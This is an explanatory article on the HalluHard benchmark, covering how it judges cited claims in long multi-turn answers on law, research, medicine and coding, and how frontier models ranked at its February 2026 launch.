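# HalluHard hallucination leaderboard: how frontier models ranked in early 2026

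## What is HalluHard, and what does it test?

HalluHard measures how often language models make factual claims that their cited sources do not support. When it launched in February 2026, the best performer was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, which hallucinated in 30.2% of judged cases. Without web search, the same model hallucinated in 60.0%.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can produce fluent but unsupported text, usually called "hallucination". Readers find it hard to catch because an invented court ruling looks much like a real one. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) released HalluHard, a test for hallucination, on 1 February 2026 in *HALLUHARD*. Dongyang Fan, Sebastien Delsad and Nicolas Flammarion work at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. The fourth author, Maksym Andriushchenko, works in Germany at the ELLIS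 Institute Tübingen and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. The project is part of Martin Jaggi's Machine Learning and Optimization Laboratory at EPFL, according to *HalluHard*, a project page from the university's Center for Digital Trust (C4DT).

The HalluHard team publishes each model's rank and hallucination rate (lower is better) on a public site, the *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*. It has also published the code so that others can run the test. The launch paper covered 17 configurations of models from six developers. Only two of the 17 had web search.

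The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* presented the result as a rebuttal to Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's statement that language models no longer hallucinate. It reported that even the best system produces incorrect information in nearly a third of cases. "Incorrect" is slightly inaccurate because HalluHard counts unsupported claims, which can be true.

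### What counts as a hallucination

Fan and colleagues define hallucination by groundedness. A hallucination is a statement with no support in either the documents given to the model during the conversation ("in-context" knowledge) or what the model learned in training and stores in its parameters ("in-parameter" knowledge).

This definition is narrower than the everyday use of "hallucination". If a search tool fetches an irrelevant document and the model summarises it accurately, the authors would call that a retrieval error. If the model accurately reproduces stale or skewed training data, they blame the data. If it writes that 1+1=3, the paper's own example, they call that faulty reasoning. They want separate tests for each of these because each depends on a different ability.

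Under this definition, a model that accurately reports a medical guideline withdrawn last year passes, but a model that gives the right dose of a drug fails if it attributes the dose to a guideline that never mentions the drug.

*HalluLens* (2025), an earlier benchmark by Bang and colleagues, uses the same definition and distinguishes hallucination from factuality, meaning agreement with real-world facts. The definition is hard to apply because outsiders cannot inspect a commercial model's training data to check whether it supports a given sentence. Bang and colleagues therefore built tasks from Wikipedia articles, assuming that most leading models had trained on Wikipedia. Fan and colleagues object that in a long, open-ended answer the model may be drawing on another source, so a conflict with Wikipedia is weak evidence of hallucination.

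HalluHard requires the model to name its source. If the source exists and supports the claim, that counts as evidence that the model was drawing on it. If nobody can find the source, the claim counts as a hallucination. The outcome that turns out to matter most is a third one, in which the model correctly cites a real source but the claim goes beyond what the source contains.

HalluHard uses citation as an imperfect proxy for groundedness. If a model learned a fact from one document but cites another, HalluHard marks it as a hallucination even though the training data supported the fact. Hallucination is also harder to distinguish from retrieval error when search is on, because if the search tool fails to open a paper and the model describes it anyway, that counts as a hallucination. For lawyers and doctors, though, the proxy is arguably more useful than groundedness itself, because they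 can check a citation but not what was in the training data.

In arguing for its definition, the HalluHard paper says models must quote their sources verbatim, but the instruction it prints for legal questions requires only precise in-text citations. In practice, then, the test is whether the source supports the claim, and a fair paraphrase is enough.

### Why the older tests had stopped working

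By late 2025, the top scores on the best-known tests of factual accuracy were close to the maximum, at least under some conditions. SimpleQA was the clearest case. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), OpenAI's Wei, Nguyen and colleagues assembled 4,326 short questions, each with a single indisputable answer, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). The question writers kept a question only if at least one of four OpenAI models had got it wrong. The test was hard for its time. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly, and o1-preview, the best model in the paper, answered 42.7%.

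Web search changed this. Fan and colleagues cite 90% accuracy for a search-enabled version of GPT-4o and 95.1% for GPT-5-thinking with search, the reasoning version of OpenAI's 2025 flagship.

A perfect score was never possible because some answers in the key are doubtful. To find out how many, Wei and colleagues had a new person answer 1,000 randomly chosen questions. The automatic grader marked 56 of those answers wrong. Fifteen of the 56 were the grader's mistakes, and in 13 more the person had answered incompletely or misread a source. The other 28 questions had real defects, such as ambiguous wording or two reputable sources that disagree, which puts the error rate at around 3%. At that rate, the full set contains roughly 130 flawed questions. A model that scores 95.1% misses about 210, so few questions remain on which strong search-enabled models can differ.

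The argument holds only with search on, as Fan and colleagues state. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document released with the model, reports that GPT-5-thinking without web access answers 55% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 40% incorrectly. SimpleQA was therefore still far from solved as a test of what a model knows unaided. Its weakness was that it asks short questions with single answers that a search engine can find.

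The usual test for longer answers was LongFact, whose prompts ask for detailed accounts of a specific object, such as a person or place, or of a broad concept. To grade its models' answers, OpenAI had its o3 model list every relevant factual claim, then use a browser to mark each one true, false or unsure. OpenAI's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* shows GPT-5-thinking at 1.1% on concepts and 1.4% on objects, so there was little room to improve even without search.

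According to a *Nature* passage reposted on Human Progress, GPT-4o had an offline error rate of 1.1% on LongFact's questions about people and places, slightly lower than GPT-5's 1.4%. GPT-4o is an older model with no reasoning mode. LongFact could still be used to identify a weak performer (o3's error rate was 7.9%), but it is not much use for ranking flagship models, because GPT-5 trails the model it replaced by 0.3 percentage points.

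In the same passage, Asai, a researcher whom *Nature* quotes on AI tools for literature reviews, reported that GPT-5 without internet access got citations wrong 39% of the time. It produced half as many bad citations as GPT-4o, but its error rate was still far above 1%. Fan and colleagues attribute the low LongFact figures to its choice of subjects, which tend to have extensive coverage on the web. They cite earlier studies that found higher hallucination rates for subjects without a Wikipedia page.

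When Wei and colleagues introduced SimpleQA, they called it an open question whether accuracy on short answers carries over to long ones full of facts. Both tests also graded a single answer to a single question, whereas people who use chatbots for work tend to read the answer and then ask more questions.

### The 950 questions

HalluHard tests models on questions that need long answers, in subjects where details are scarce and mistakes have serious consequences. Each conversation opens with one of 950 prepared "seed" questions: 250 each on legal cases, research questions and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. The questions draw on material such as bar exams, scientific abstracts and published guidelines, and domain experts reviewed the ones that a language model generated.

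One of HalluHard's legal questions concerns a mechanic on trial for the aggravated assault of a nurse. A defence witness will testify that, the night before the alleged crime, the mechanic spoke of going to visit his mother in a city some 1,000 miles away, and the model must decide whether this testimony is admissible. A SimpleQA grader would accept a yes or no, but HalluHard also requires the reasoning and the legal authorities behind it. Each rule or precedent the model cites is another claim that may not match its source.

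Programmers rarely cite sources for a line of code, so for coding questions the test instead checks for packages that do not exist, installation commands that cannot work, and calls to functions that nobody wrote. A typical question asks for examples of five libraries in the programming language Scala that perform a particular networking task. One fabrication listed in the paper is an instruction to import "torchlite", a plausible name for a package.

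The launch results use only part of the 950-question pool. To limit costs, the authors ran 100 questions in each of the three citation-based domains and all 200 in coding, for a total of 500 conversations per model.

### How a conversation runs

Each conversation has three turns. The model under test receives the seed question and a standing instruction to cite its sources. In the legal version, every sentence that relies on a legal authority or an outside factual source must end with a citation, and any list of references at the end may contain only items already cited in the text. A model therefore can't satisfy these rules by writing an essay without citations and adding a bibliography.

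After the model answers, a second language model plays the user, reading the conversation so far and writing one follow-up question. In the legal version, it is told to ask something specific that a practitioner or student might naturally ask next and that builds on what has already come up. The testing software adds the citation instruction again and sends the entire conversation, including the new question, to the model being tested. This process repeats once, and the conversation ends with the third answer. An automated judge then checks claims from all three answers against the sources they cite or, in coding, checks each answer as a whole.

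The leaderboard site illustrates this with a short conversation about hallucination. The seed question is what people mean when they complain that language models "hallucinate", and the model answers with a definition and a citation. The follow-up is a request for a straightforward benchmark. The model recommends SimpleQA, cites the 2024 paper by Wei and colleagues, and says the benchmark's questions cover diverse topics and "time-sensitive knowledge". The last question is about open-ended answers, and the model brings up LongFact.

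The second answer contains a hallucination. The paper exists, the citation is correct, and SimpleQA does cover diverse topics, but Wei and colleagues deliberately excluded time-sensitive material. They required that answers not change over time, so a question about a character's partner in *Grey's Anatomy* had to name the season. Checking only that the paper was real would have missed the error, so the judge has to read the source as well as find it.

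The second model writes each follow-up question in response to the tested model's last answer, so any two tested models share the seed question but will get different second and third questions. This makes the conversations more lifelike but the comparison between models a little less exact, which seems a reasonable trade over hundreds of conversations.

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose as conversations went on. Fan and colleagues suggest that models build on their own earlier mistakes, which stay in the conversation. As evidence, they measured the share of incorrect first-turn references that came back later. In research conversations, it was about 20% for GPT-5.2 without its reasoning mode and about 4% for Claude Opus 4.5 without search. Four of the seven models they checked were below 7%, so repeated references can hardly explain the whole increase. Later questions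 may also be harder, because the model that writes them is instructed to be specific, and the paper doesn't include an experiment to separate these two effects. In coding, hallucination rates fell as conversations went on. Those conversations tend to begin with a request to build something and narrow to fixing one function, which the researchers think leaves fewer opportunities to make things up.

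## How does HalluHard turn a conversation into a hallucination rate?

Each HalluHard conversation produces three long answers with many citations, and there is no answer key to grade them against. Grading them means identifying their claims, finding the cited sources and deciding whether each source supports its claim. This is slow work for people. Two postgraduate students recruited by the HalluHard team needed around 10 hours to extract and check about 120 claims from ten answers, because they first had to understand the papers. The launch results involved up to 4,500 such claims for each of 17 model configurations, which could take more than 6,000 hours at the students' pace.

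The team therefore built an automated judge around GPT-5-mini-thinking, a smaller OpenAI model in its reasoning mode. The judge follows one procedure for law, research and medicine, and a shorter one for coding.

### Extracting the claims

The judge first lists the cited claims in each answer. In a legal answer, it copies each passage that names an authority and attributes something to it, such as a rule or a holding, with one authority per entry. It leaves out a case that appears only in a "see also" list, because there is no claim to check. If the citations are grouped at the end, it may use only those that a footnote number or similar marker links to a particular sentence. It also skips expressions of uncertainty.

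The judge therefore never checks sentences without citations, so the hallucination rate covers only claims for which a model cited a source. The instruction to cite every factual statement should keep uncited sentences rare, but if a model omits citations for doubtful claims, those claims go unchecked.

The software then picks five claims at random from each answer. The ten research answers that the students checked had about twelve claims each, so five would be less than half of the claims in a typical one.

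### Finding and reading the sources

For each sampled claim, a planning model writes a search query and sends it to Serper, a service that returns Google results. Each search returns five sources. The planner opens a few in full, typically no more than two web pages and one PDF, and searches again if it judges the evidence insufficient, for up to five rounds in total. A difficult claim can therefore involve 25 search results and about 15 full documents.

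That is far more text than the judge model receives. The software cuts the documents into blocks and keeps those closest in meaning to the claim, up to about 1,500 words. It compares meanings using an embedding model, which converts each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. For a court opinion of 15,000 words, the judge model would receive at most a tenth. This is usually enough if the claim concerns one holding, but a qualification elsewhere in the opinion could be left out if its wording is very different from the claim's.

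GPT-5-mini-thinking then compares the claim with the selected text. If it cannot decide, the claim goes to a model with built-in web search, which chooses its own queries and pages.

### Why the judge opens the documents

SAFE, an older method published with LongFact in 2024, relies on search snippets, the few lines of text that Google shows under each result. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how SAFE splits an answer into single facts, rewrites each one so that it makes sense on its own, and discards those it considers irrelevant. By default, it then runs five searches for each remaining fact and judges the fact from the results. In the paper's tests, this took about 29 minutes and cost $0.49 per answer.

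Search snippets often don't contain enough information to show whether a claim is true. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, gave human annotators the titles and snippets of up to ten Google results for each of 320 claims. The annotators confirmed 55% of the claims and refuted fewer than 3%. Another 40% had at least one part that the results neither supported nor contradicted. If a grader counts every unconfirmed claim as an error, as HalluHard's mostly does, its error rate would depend on how much information the snippets contain as well as on the quality of the answers.

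There is some evidence that opening the page helps. Zhao and colleagues built a checker that consults a full Wikipedia page first and runs a single Google search only if the page doesn't support the fact. It matched the majority verdict of human annotators on 89.3% of 786 biographical facts, compared with 84.5% for SAFE. The researchers attribute the improvement to the fuller context of a whole page and to fewer duplicate and distracting results. FActScore, an earlier method that relies on one Wikipedia page, matched on 70.0%, so a full page is of little use if it is the wrong one. HalluHard has an advantage because each claim names the document the judge should look for.

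Models that answer questions also do worse when they rely on snippets than when they open the page. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) reports that when open-weight models answered sports questions from snippets alone, 53 of 262 answers were out of date. When they cited a page they had opened, 1 of 48 was, though 48 is a small sample.

The HalluHard team ran SAFE on the same claims as its own judge. One claim was about leptoquarks, hypothetical particles that might contribute to a rare decay of B mesons. SAFE found snippets from a general review of the subject and marked the claim unsupported because they didn't mention the decay. HalluHard's judge opened the review, which did discuss the decay. Missing context like this explained half of the cases in which HalluHard's judge was right about the content and SAFE was wrong. The rest depended on how strictly each judge treated differences in wording.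 Overall, HalluHard's judge agreed with the human annotators somewhat more often than SAFE did.

SAFE also tends to pad its list of facts. Song and colleagues found that it extracted "3.2 is a number" from one text. From another, it extracted two separate claims, that Longwood House is a place and that it is a Napoleonic museum. Easy facts like these lower the error rate. HalluHard avoids most of them by extracting only claims that come with a citation.

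### The rules that decide a claim

The judge gives two verdicts on each claim, one on the reference and one on the content. Fan and colleagues count the claim as a hallucination if either fails.

The reference passes only if the source exists online and every detail in the citation matches it. With a court case, that can mean the parties' names, the volume and page of the law report, the court and the year. The judge may suggest a correction but may not apply it, and a citation vague enough to fit several works fails. In one research answer, a model gave the pages of a 1992 article in the *American Journal of Physics* as 637 to 644. The publisher's record gives the last page as 645, so the judge failed the reference, although the human annotator had accepted it.

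The content passes only if the source supports every element of the claim. A paraphrase is fine if it is clearly equivalent.

| What the judge finds | Reference | Content | Hallucination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source matches the citation and supports the whole claim | Pass | Pass | No |
| The source matches the citation but supports only part of the claim | Pass | Fail | Yes |
| The source is real but a detail of the citation is wrong | Fail | Fail | Yes |
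| No such source turns up | Fail | Fail | Yes |
| The model says that it doesn't know or needs to check | Not applicable | Not applicable | No |
| A website blocks access or is down | Not applicable | Not applicable | No |

If a claim's reference fails, its content automatically fails too, because the claim can't be attributed to a verified source. Adding the two failure rates together would therefore count many claims twice. The rules also don't weight failures by severity, so a wrong final page number counts as much as an invented Supreme Court ruling.

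The requirement of full support is strict but not unusual. Song and colleagues use the same rule. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) reuses SAFE's grading instructions and adds that one unsupported element makes the whole statement unsupported, which improved the grading of claims that contained several pieces of information.

The last two rows of the table favour the model. Abstentions never count against it, and most never reach the judge because the extractor skips them. A model also loses no points when a publisher's website fails to load, but it does lose points when the site loads and the search finds nothing that matches the citation.

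The leaderboard site's SimpleQA example shows how these rules work. In it, a model cites a real paper but gets one detail wrong. The citation gives only "Wei et al., 2024", which could also mean the 2024 paper that introduced LongFact, whose first author is also named Wei. But the model also names SimpleQA, which identifies the paper, so the reference passes.

The judge then checks the content of the claim, which says that SimpleQA's questions are challenging, seek facts, cover diverse topics, and cover time-sensitive knowledge. The paper by Wei and colleagues supports the first three properties but not the fourth, so the claim counts as one full hallucination.

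The rule that answers must stay the same over time appears in the SimpleQA paper's section on how the team collected its questions, not in the abstract. A checker that saw only a snippet of the abstract might have rejected the claim for lack of evidence, but it would have been right only by luck. Judging a claim this way gave SAFE the wrong answer on leptoquarks.

### How coding differs

For coding, GPT-5-mini with web search reviews each answer as a whole instead of checking claims one at a time. Programs often define their own functions, and a judge that searched the web for one of those in isolation would find nothing and wrongly report it as made up. The code Fan and colleagues released has a separate mode for this whole-answer review.

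The judge checks packages, installation steps and function calls in turn. To save time, it moves on to the next category as soon as it finds an error. Any error makes the whole answer count as a hallucination, so one wrong parameter in 200 lines scores the same as code built on a library that doesn't exist.

### The two formulas

For law, research and medicine, the hallucination rate is

H = 100% × (hallucinated claims ÷ extracted and verifiable claims).

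For coding, it is

H = 100% × (hallucinated responses ÷ all responses).

Each of the three citation-based domains has 100 seed questions, with three turns per question and up to five claims per turn, for a maximum of 1,500 claims. Some answers contain fewer than five claims, so the totals vary. On legal questions, Claude Opus 4.5 without search produced 1,454 claims and GPT-5.2 without its reasoning mode produced 1,267. Coding always gives 600 responses, from 200 seed questions with three turns each.

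The fixed sample stops a long answer from counting for more than a short one. The HalluHard team argues that it also reduces the old problem of models raising their accuracy by saying less, but it only partly solves that problem. A model that makes five safe claims and stops will still score better than one that makes the same five and then attempts ten harder ones, because the random sample from the second answer will include some of the harder claims.

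Song and colleagues, following SAFE, handle this with a score that also rewards the number of supported claims. Their target number of claims, K, is the median across all the models' answers in a domain. An answer's precision is the share of its claims that the evidence supports. Its recall is the number of supported claims divided by K, up to a maximum of 1, and its score is the harmonic mean of the two. If K is 20, an answer with five claims, all of them supported, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, for a score of 0.4. Under HalluHard's formula, the same answer has a hallucination rate of 0%. A low rate on HalluHard is therefore evidence that a model's citations are reliable, but little evidence of how much a reader would learn from its answers.

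### What 30.2% means

The headline figure for each model is the plain average of its four domain rates. Claude Opus 4.5 with web search scored 33.0% on legal cases, 29.6% on research questions, 29.2% on medical guidelines and 29.0% on coding:

(33.0 + 29.6 + 29.2 + 29.0) ÷ 4 = 30.2.

Each domain has the same weight, although coding supplies only 600 of up to 5,100 judged items. Pooling all the items would barely change the result for this configuration, giving about 30.4% if each of the other domains had a full 1,500 claims. Without search, pooling would raise the same model's average from 60.0% to about 66%, because its coding rate of 25.7% would count for less.

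The larger problem is that the average mixes two units. Three of the four numbers are shares of claims, while the coding number is a share of whole answers. When The Decoder reported that Claude hallucinated in about 30 percent of cases, "cases" therefore included both claims and answers. Roughly 30% of Claude's coding answers contained an error, but the proportion was probably much higher in the other three domains.

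To see why, suppose each claim has a 30% chance of being a hallucination, regardless of the others. The probability that all five sampled claims in an answer are sound is then 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so about 83% of answers would contain at least one hallucination among those five. With twelve claims per answer, the figure would be almost 99%.

Real errors are not independent, and clustering lowers these figures. If a model invents a source and cites it for three claims, all three fail. In the extreme case, where every claim in an answer is wrong or every claim is right, a 30% claim rate would mean that only 30% of answers contained an error. The true proportion is between 30% and 100%.

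The sample is also less informative because its claims are clustered within conversations. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that the usual formula for the margin of error doesn't hold when test items come in groups. If results within each group are perfectly correlated, each group counts as only one observation. The 1,500 claims from HalluHard's legal questions would then count as 100 observations, one per conversation, though the actual loss is presumably much smaller.

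Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.1 between errors in neighbouring facts in biographies written by GPT-4o, and almost none between errors in facts further apart. That would suggest a figure not far below 83%. However, their calculation measures each fact against the average for its own biography, so it misses any clustering that arises because some biographies have many more errors than others. HalluHard's questions vary a great deal in difficulty, so this second kind of clustering could easily matter more.

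OpenAI has published error rates per claim and per response for real ChatGPT traffic. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from August 2025, 12.7% of o3's claims were incorrect, and 22.0% of its responses contained at least one major error. With roughly nine claims per response, independent errors would have affected about 70% of responses. Errors may cluster in the same responses, which would explain part of the gap, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because OpenAI counted minor errors only in the rate for claims. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* also reports that error rates per claim are far lower than error rates per response, because most responses contain many claims.

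## How did the flagship models rank at the February 2026 launch?

Claude Opus 4.5 with web search ranked first, with a hallucination rate of 30.2%, followed by GPT-5.2-thinking with web search at 38.2%. Every other configuration was above 50%. The HalluHard team chose from the models that six developers were selling in late 2025, including their flagships and some smaller, cheaper models. The ranking reflects early 2026, and newer models have since replaced those tested. OpenAI, for instance, now writes its developer guide for the GPT-6.2 family.

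In the table, "thinking" marks a model with its reasoning mode on, which means it works through a problem before answering. The effort column shows how much reasoning the HalluHard team recorded each model as set to do. Anthropic's and Google's models don't carry the "thinking" label, but the team lists them all at high effort.

| Rank | Configuration | Developer | Reasoning effort | Average hallucination rate (%) |
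|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | Anthropic | High | 30.2 |
| 2 | GPT-5.2-thinking with web search | OpenAI | Medium | 38.2 |
| 3 | GPT-5.2-thinking | OpenAI | Medium | 53.8 |
| 4 | GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | None | 58.8 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | High | 60.0 |
| 6 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | High | 61.9 |
| 7 | GPT-5-thinking | OpenAI | Medium | 64.8 |
| 8 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | High | 65.6 |
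| 9 | Gemini 3 Flash | Google | High | 69.5 |
| 10 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | None | 71.8 |
| 11 | DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek | None | 75.8 |
| 12 | GPT-5-mini | OpenAI | Minimal | 75.9 |
| 13 | DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek | Standard | 76.8 |
| 14 | GLM-4.7-thinking | Z.ai | Standard | 77.1 |
| 15 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | High | 79.5 |
| 16 | Kimi-K2-thinking | Moonshot AI | Standard | 80.1 |
| 17 | GPT-5-nano | OpenAI | Minimal | 85.1 |

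The gaps between adjacent ranks vary widely. Second and third place are 15.6 points apart, while the four configurations from 11th to 14th are within 1.3 points of each other, so another run might well reorder them.

In their written summary, Fan and colleagues put the hallucination rate of both search configurations at about 30%. That is right for Opus 4.5, but the results table lists 38.2% for GPT-5.2-thinking, as The Decoder also reported. The table is the better source for comparing the two, and by its figures GPT-5.2-thinking hallucinated about a quarter more often than Opus 4.5.

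### First place depends on web search

Without search, Opus 4.5 loses its lead, and the top four are GPT-5.2-thinking (53.8%), GPT-5.2 (58.8%), Opus 4.5 (60.0%) and Gemini 3 Pro (61.9%). GPT-5.2-thinking and GPT-5.2 are the same model with reasoning on and off, so Opus 4.5 ranks third among configurations but second among models. Search lowered Opus 4.5's hallucination rate by 29.8 points and GPT-5.2-thinking's by only 15.6, possibly because the two models retrieve different kinds of sources.

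The relevant rows therefore depend on how someone uses the model. The top two apply to a lawyer whose chatbot searches the web. A programmer who calls a model through its API, the interface that lets other software use it, usually has to turn search on, and will otherwise get results closer to those in the lower rows.

HalluHard reports search runs for only one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI, although its team had access to both companies' search tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could well have placed third with search. Its hallucination rate without search was 65.6%, and half the improvement Opus 4.5 got from search would have lowered it to about 51%, below GPT-5.2-thinking's rate without search.

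Gemini 3 Pro was close behind Opus 4.5 without search. It has no score with search because HalluHard's judge couldn't open the links from Vertex AI Search, the Google service that supplied its search results. A developer described what looks like the same problem in *Feature Request*, a post on Google's AI developer forum. The Gemini API returned the name of each website and a redirect link through Google's servers, but not the page's address.

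Leaving Gemini out of the search results was probably the right decision. The judge penalizes a model for a citation too vague to identify a source, but not for a page that won't load. Gemini's score with search would have depended heavily on which of these rules the judge applied to each broken link. Without that score, it is unclear whether Gemini 3 Pro with search would have beaten either of the two leaders.

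The team gives a different reason for leaving out search runs of the open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. It says their APIs had no native web search. That may not have been true of all of them, since Kimi's API documentation describes a built-in search function that developers can turn on and that Kimi's own system runs. However, this documentation dates from later in 2026 and covers the newer models K2.6 and K3, so it doesn't show whether the function worked with K2-thinking in January.

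GLM-4.7's position is even less clear. *Chat Completion*, a page of Z.ai's API reference, lists web search as a tool type and GLM-4.7 as an available model. But a line on the same page limits the tools to functions, which developers have to write themselves.

The researchers could have avoided the problem by connecting the same search tool to every model. Kimi's documentation explains how to replace its built-in search with one's own code. A shared tool would have put the models on equal terms but made the test less realistic, because in the products people buy, the developer supplies both the model and the search. The 8-point gap between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-thinking therefore reflects both the models and their search tools, and the ranking doesn't show how much of it comes from the models themselves.

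### Larger and newer models did better

Within each family, the larger model had the lower hallucination rate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish these models' parameter counts, so "larger" here refers to a model's place in the product range, which is a rough measure of size.

Hallucination rates in OpenAI's GPT-5 family fell from 85.1% for nano to 75.9% for mini and 71.8% for the standard model. Anthropic's fell from 79.5% for Haiku to 65.6% for Sonnet and 60.0% for Opus. Google had only two models in the test, Gemini 3 Flash at 69.5% and Gemini 3 Pro at 61.9%. In both three-model families, the larger improvement was between the smallest and middle models. For example, Sonnet was 13.9 points better than Haiku, but Opus was only 5.6 points better than Sonnet.

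Extra reasoning can't explain why the largest GPT-5 model did best. HalluHard tested the standard GPT-5 with no reasoning and the smaller nano and mini models at minimal reasoning effort.

Fan and colleagues report that larger or newer models do substantially better in every domain. That is nearly true, but GPT-5 did no better than GPT-5-mini on medical questions, where both had hallucination rates just under 93%.

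OpenAI is the only developer with two generations of flagship in the launch results, GPT-5 from August 2025 and GPT-5.2 from December. With reasoning off, GPT-5.2 had a hallucination rate of 58.8%, 13.0 points lower than GPT-5's 71.8%. That difference is about as large as the gap between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2's rate was 11.0 points lower than GPT-5's. GPT-5.2 without reasoning also had a lower rate than GPT-5 with reasoning.

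Some of this may come from newer training data. OpenAI's developer page, *GPT-5.2*, lists the model's knowledge cutoff as 31 August 2025. GPT-5's is 11 months earlier. Without search, a model can cite only what it learned in training, and GPT-5.2 may recall an obscure paper or guideline more easily if other documents discussed it during those 11 months. The HalluHard team also notes that which facts count as niche depends on a model's training data and cutoff date.

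No experiment in the launch paper separates the effect of newer data from that of better training. But the Claude results suggest that the cutoff date isn't the main influence. Sonnet 4.5 had a much lower hallucination rate than Haiku 4.5, even though its knowledge cutoff of January 2025 is a month earlier.

### The open-weight models were near the bottom

All four open-weight configurations, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI, finished between 11th and 16th. The best of them, DeepSeek-Chat, had a hallucination rate of 75.8%, level with GPT-5-mini and 22 percentage points behind GPT-5.2-thinking without search. Kimi-K2-thinking, at 80.1%, was ahead of only GPT-5-nano.

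None of the open-weight models had search, so the fair comparison is with proprietary models that also lacked it. GLM-4.7-thinking still trailed GPT-5-thinking by 12.3 points, and Kimi-K2-thinking trailed it by 15.3. GPT-5-thinking is older than GPT-5.2 and, like the two open-weight models, reasons before answering.

The Decoder suspects that the developers optimised these models for benchmark scores at the expense of reliability in real use, noting that Kimi and GLM normally compete with the leading models on other tests. The HalluHard results fit this suspicion, but they would look the same if the models were worse at remembering sources, a skill that many tests don't measure. Distinguishing between these explanations would require comparing the models' scores on well-known public tests with their scores on similar questions that the developers had never seen.

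The HalluHard team describes the gap as one in reasoning, mainly because DeepSeek's reasoning mode made so little difference. The comparison with GPT-5.2 suggests that reasoning explains only part of it. DeepSeek was already 17.0 points behind with reasoning off in both models, and 23.0 points behind with it on.

The team's description fits better, though, when DeepSeek is compared with the older GPT-5. DeepSeek trailed it by only 4.0 points with reasoning off and by 12.0 points with reasoning on. How much of the open-weight gap comes from reasoning therefore depends on which OpenAI model is the baseline.

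### Switching reasoning on

The launch results include three models with reasoning both on and off. Reasoning lowered GPT-5's average from 71.8% to 64.8% and GPT-5.2's from 58.8% to 53.8%. DeepSeek's rose slightly, from 75.8% for DeepSeek-Chat to 76.8% for DeepSeek-Reasoner.

DeepSeek's average combines two small, opposite effects. DeepSeek-Reasoner did better than DeepSeek-Chat in law, research and medicine, by 0.7 to 1.5 points. It did worse in coding, with errors in 74.6% of answers, compared with 67.8% for DeepSeek-Chat. The researchers conclude that the two modes show no meaningful difference, which seems right for questions that require citations but slightly too strong for coding.

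The coding test covers Python, the statistics language R, and the less common Scala and Elixir. Oddly, reasoning lowered the hallucination rates of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 in every language except Python. With reasoning, GPT-5's rate fell from 63.3% to 41.3% in Scala but rose from 28.7% to 34.7% in Python.

With 150 answers per language, the rise in Python amounts to nine more faulty answers, which could be chance. But the Python rate also rose with reasoning for the other two models, from 22.7% to 30.0% for GPT-5.2 and from 48.7% to 59.7% for DeepSeek. The researchers mention the Python exception for GPT-5 but don't explain it. Reasoning may have had less to fix in Python, where these models already made the fewest errors, but that wouldn't explain why the rates went up.

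A side experiment may explain why reasoning helps some models more than others. The HalluHard team wrote 350 short questions about obscure or invented things, such as little-known artworks and papers that don't exist, and recorded how often models said they didn't know. GPT-5.2 did so significantly more often with reasoning on, especially when the subject was real but obscure. DeepSeek tended to do so less often with reasoning on.

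The team hypothesizes that effective reasoning helps a model detect when it lacks the knowledge to answer, so it abstains instead of guessing. This would also help on HalluHard's main questions, since an abstention never counts as a hallucination. But models abstained far more on the short questions than on the long ones, so the effect on the main ranking may be small.

### Raising the effort level

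GPT-5.2's effort setting controls how many reasoning tokens, or small pieces of text, the model generates before it responds, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-5.2*. To test whether more effort lowers the hallucination rate, the HalluHard team ran GPT-5.2 at four effort levels and Opus 4.5 at three, using only the legal questions and without search.

| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate in law (%) | Claims extracted | Different sources cited |
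|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 46.4 | 1,267 | 647 |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 28.8 | 1,449 | 798 |
| GPT-5.2 | Medium | 33.5 | 1,472 | 882 |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 25.7 | 1,477 | 920 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Low | 46.2 | 1,184 | 734 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Medium | 44.7 | 1,389 | 895 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | High | 44.8 | 1,454 | 1,073 |

Raising GPT-5.2's reasoning effort from none to low cut its hallucination rate by 17.6 points. The rate then rose by 4.7 points at medium and fell by 7.8 at high. The rise at medium may be noise. When the team ran GLM-4.7 three times with different amounts of randomness in its word choice, its rate in law varied by 4.8 points, although its overall average hardly moved.

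Opus 4.5's hallucination rate stayed close to 45% at every reasoning effort level. GPT-5.2 had about the same rate with no reasoning, but from low effort upwards its rate was 11 to 19 points lower than Opus 4.5's.

Fan and colleagues say extra effort has only a weak effect because models that reason more write longer, more detailed answers, which contain more claims and so more chances to make a mistake. The counts in the table support the claim that answers get longer. Both models cited more sources at each higher effort level, and Opus 4.5 cited 46% more at high effort than at low. The number of claims probably rose more than the table shows, since the judge samples at most five from each answer.

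But the hallucination rate is the share of claims that are wrong, so adding claims raises it only if the added claims are less reliable than the rest. If an answer grows from five claims with two errors to ten claims with four, its rate is still 40%.

Opus 4.5 looks a lot like that example. Its rates imply roughly 550 hallucinated claims at low effort and 650 at high effort, but its sound claims also increased, from about 640 to 800. A reader of the longer answers would meet more errors and also learn more. The explanation fits GPT-5.2 less well, because it cited the most sources at high effort but had its lowest hallucination rate there. Length might explain the rise from low to medium effort, but something else would have to explain the improvement at high effort.

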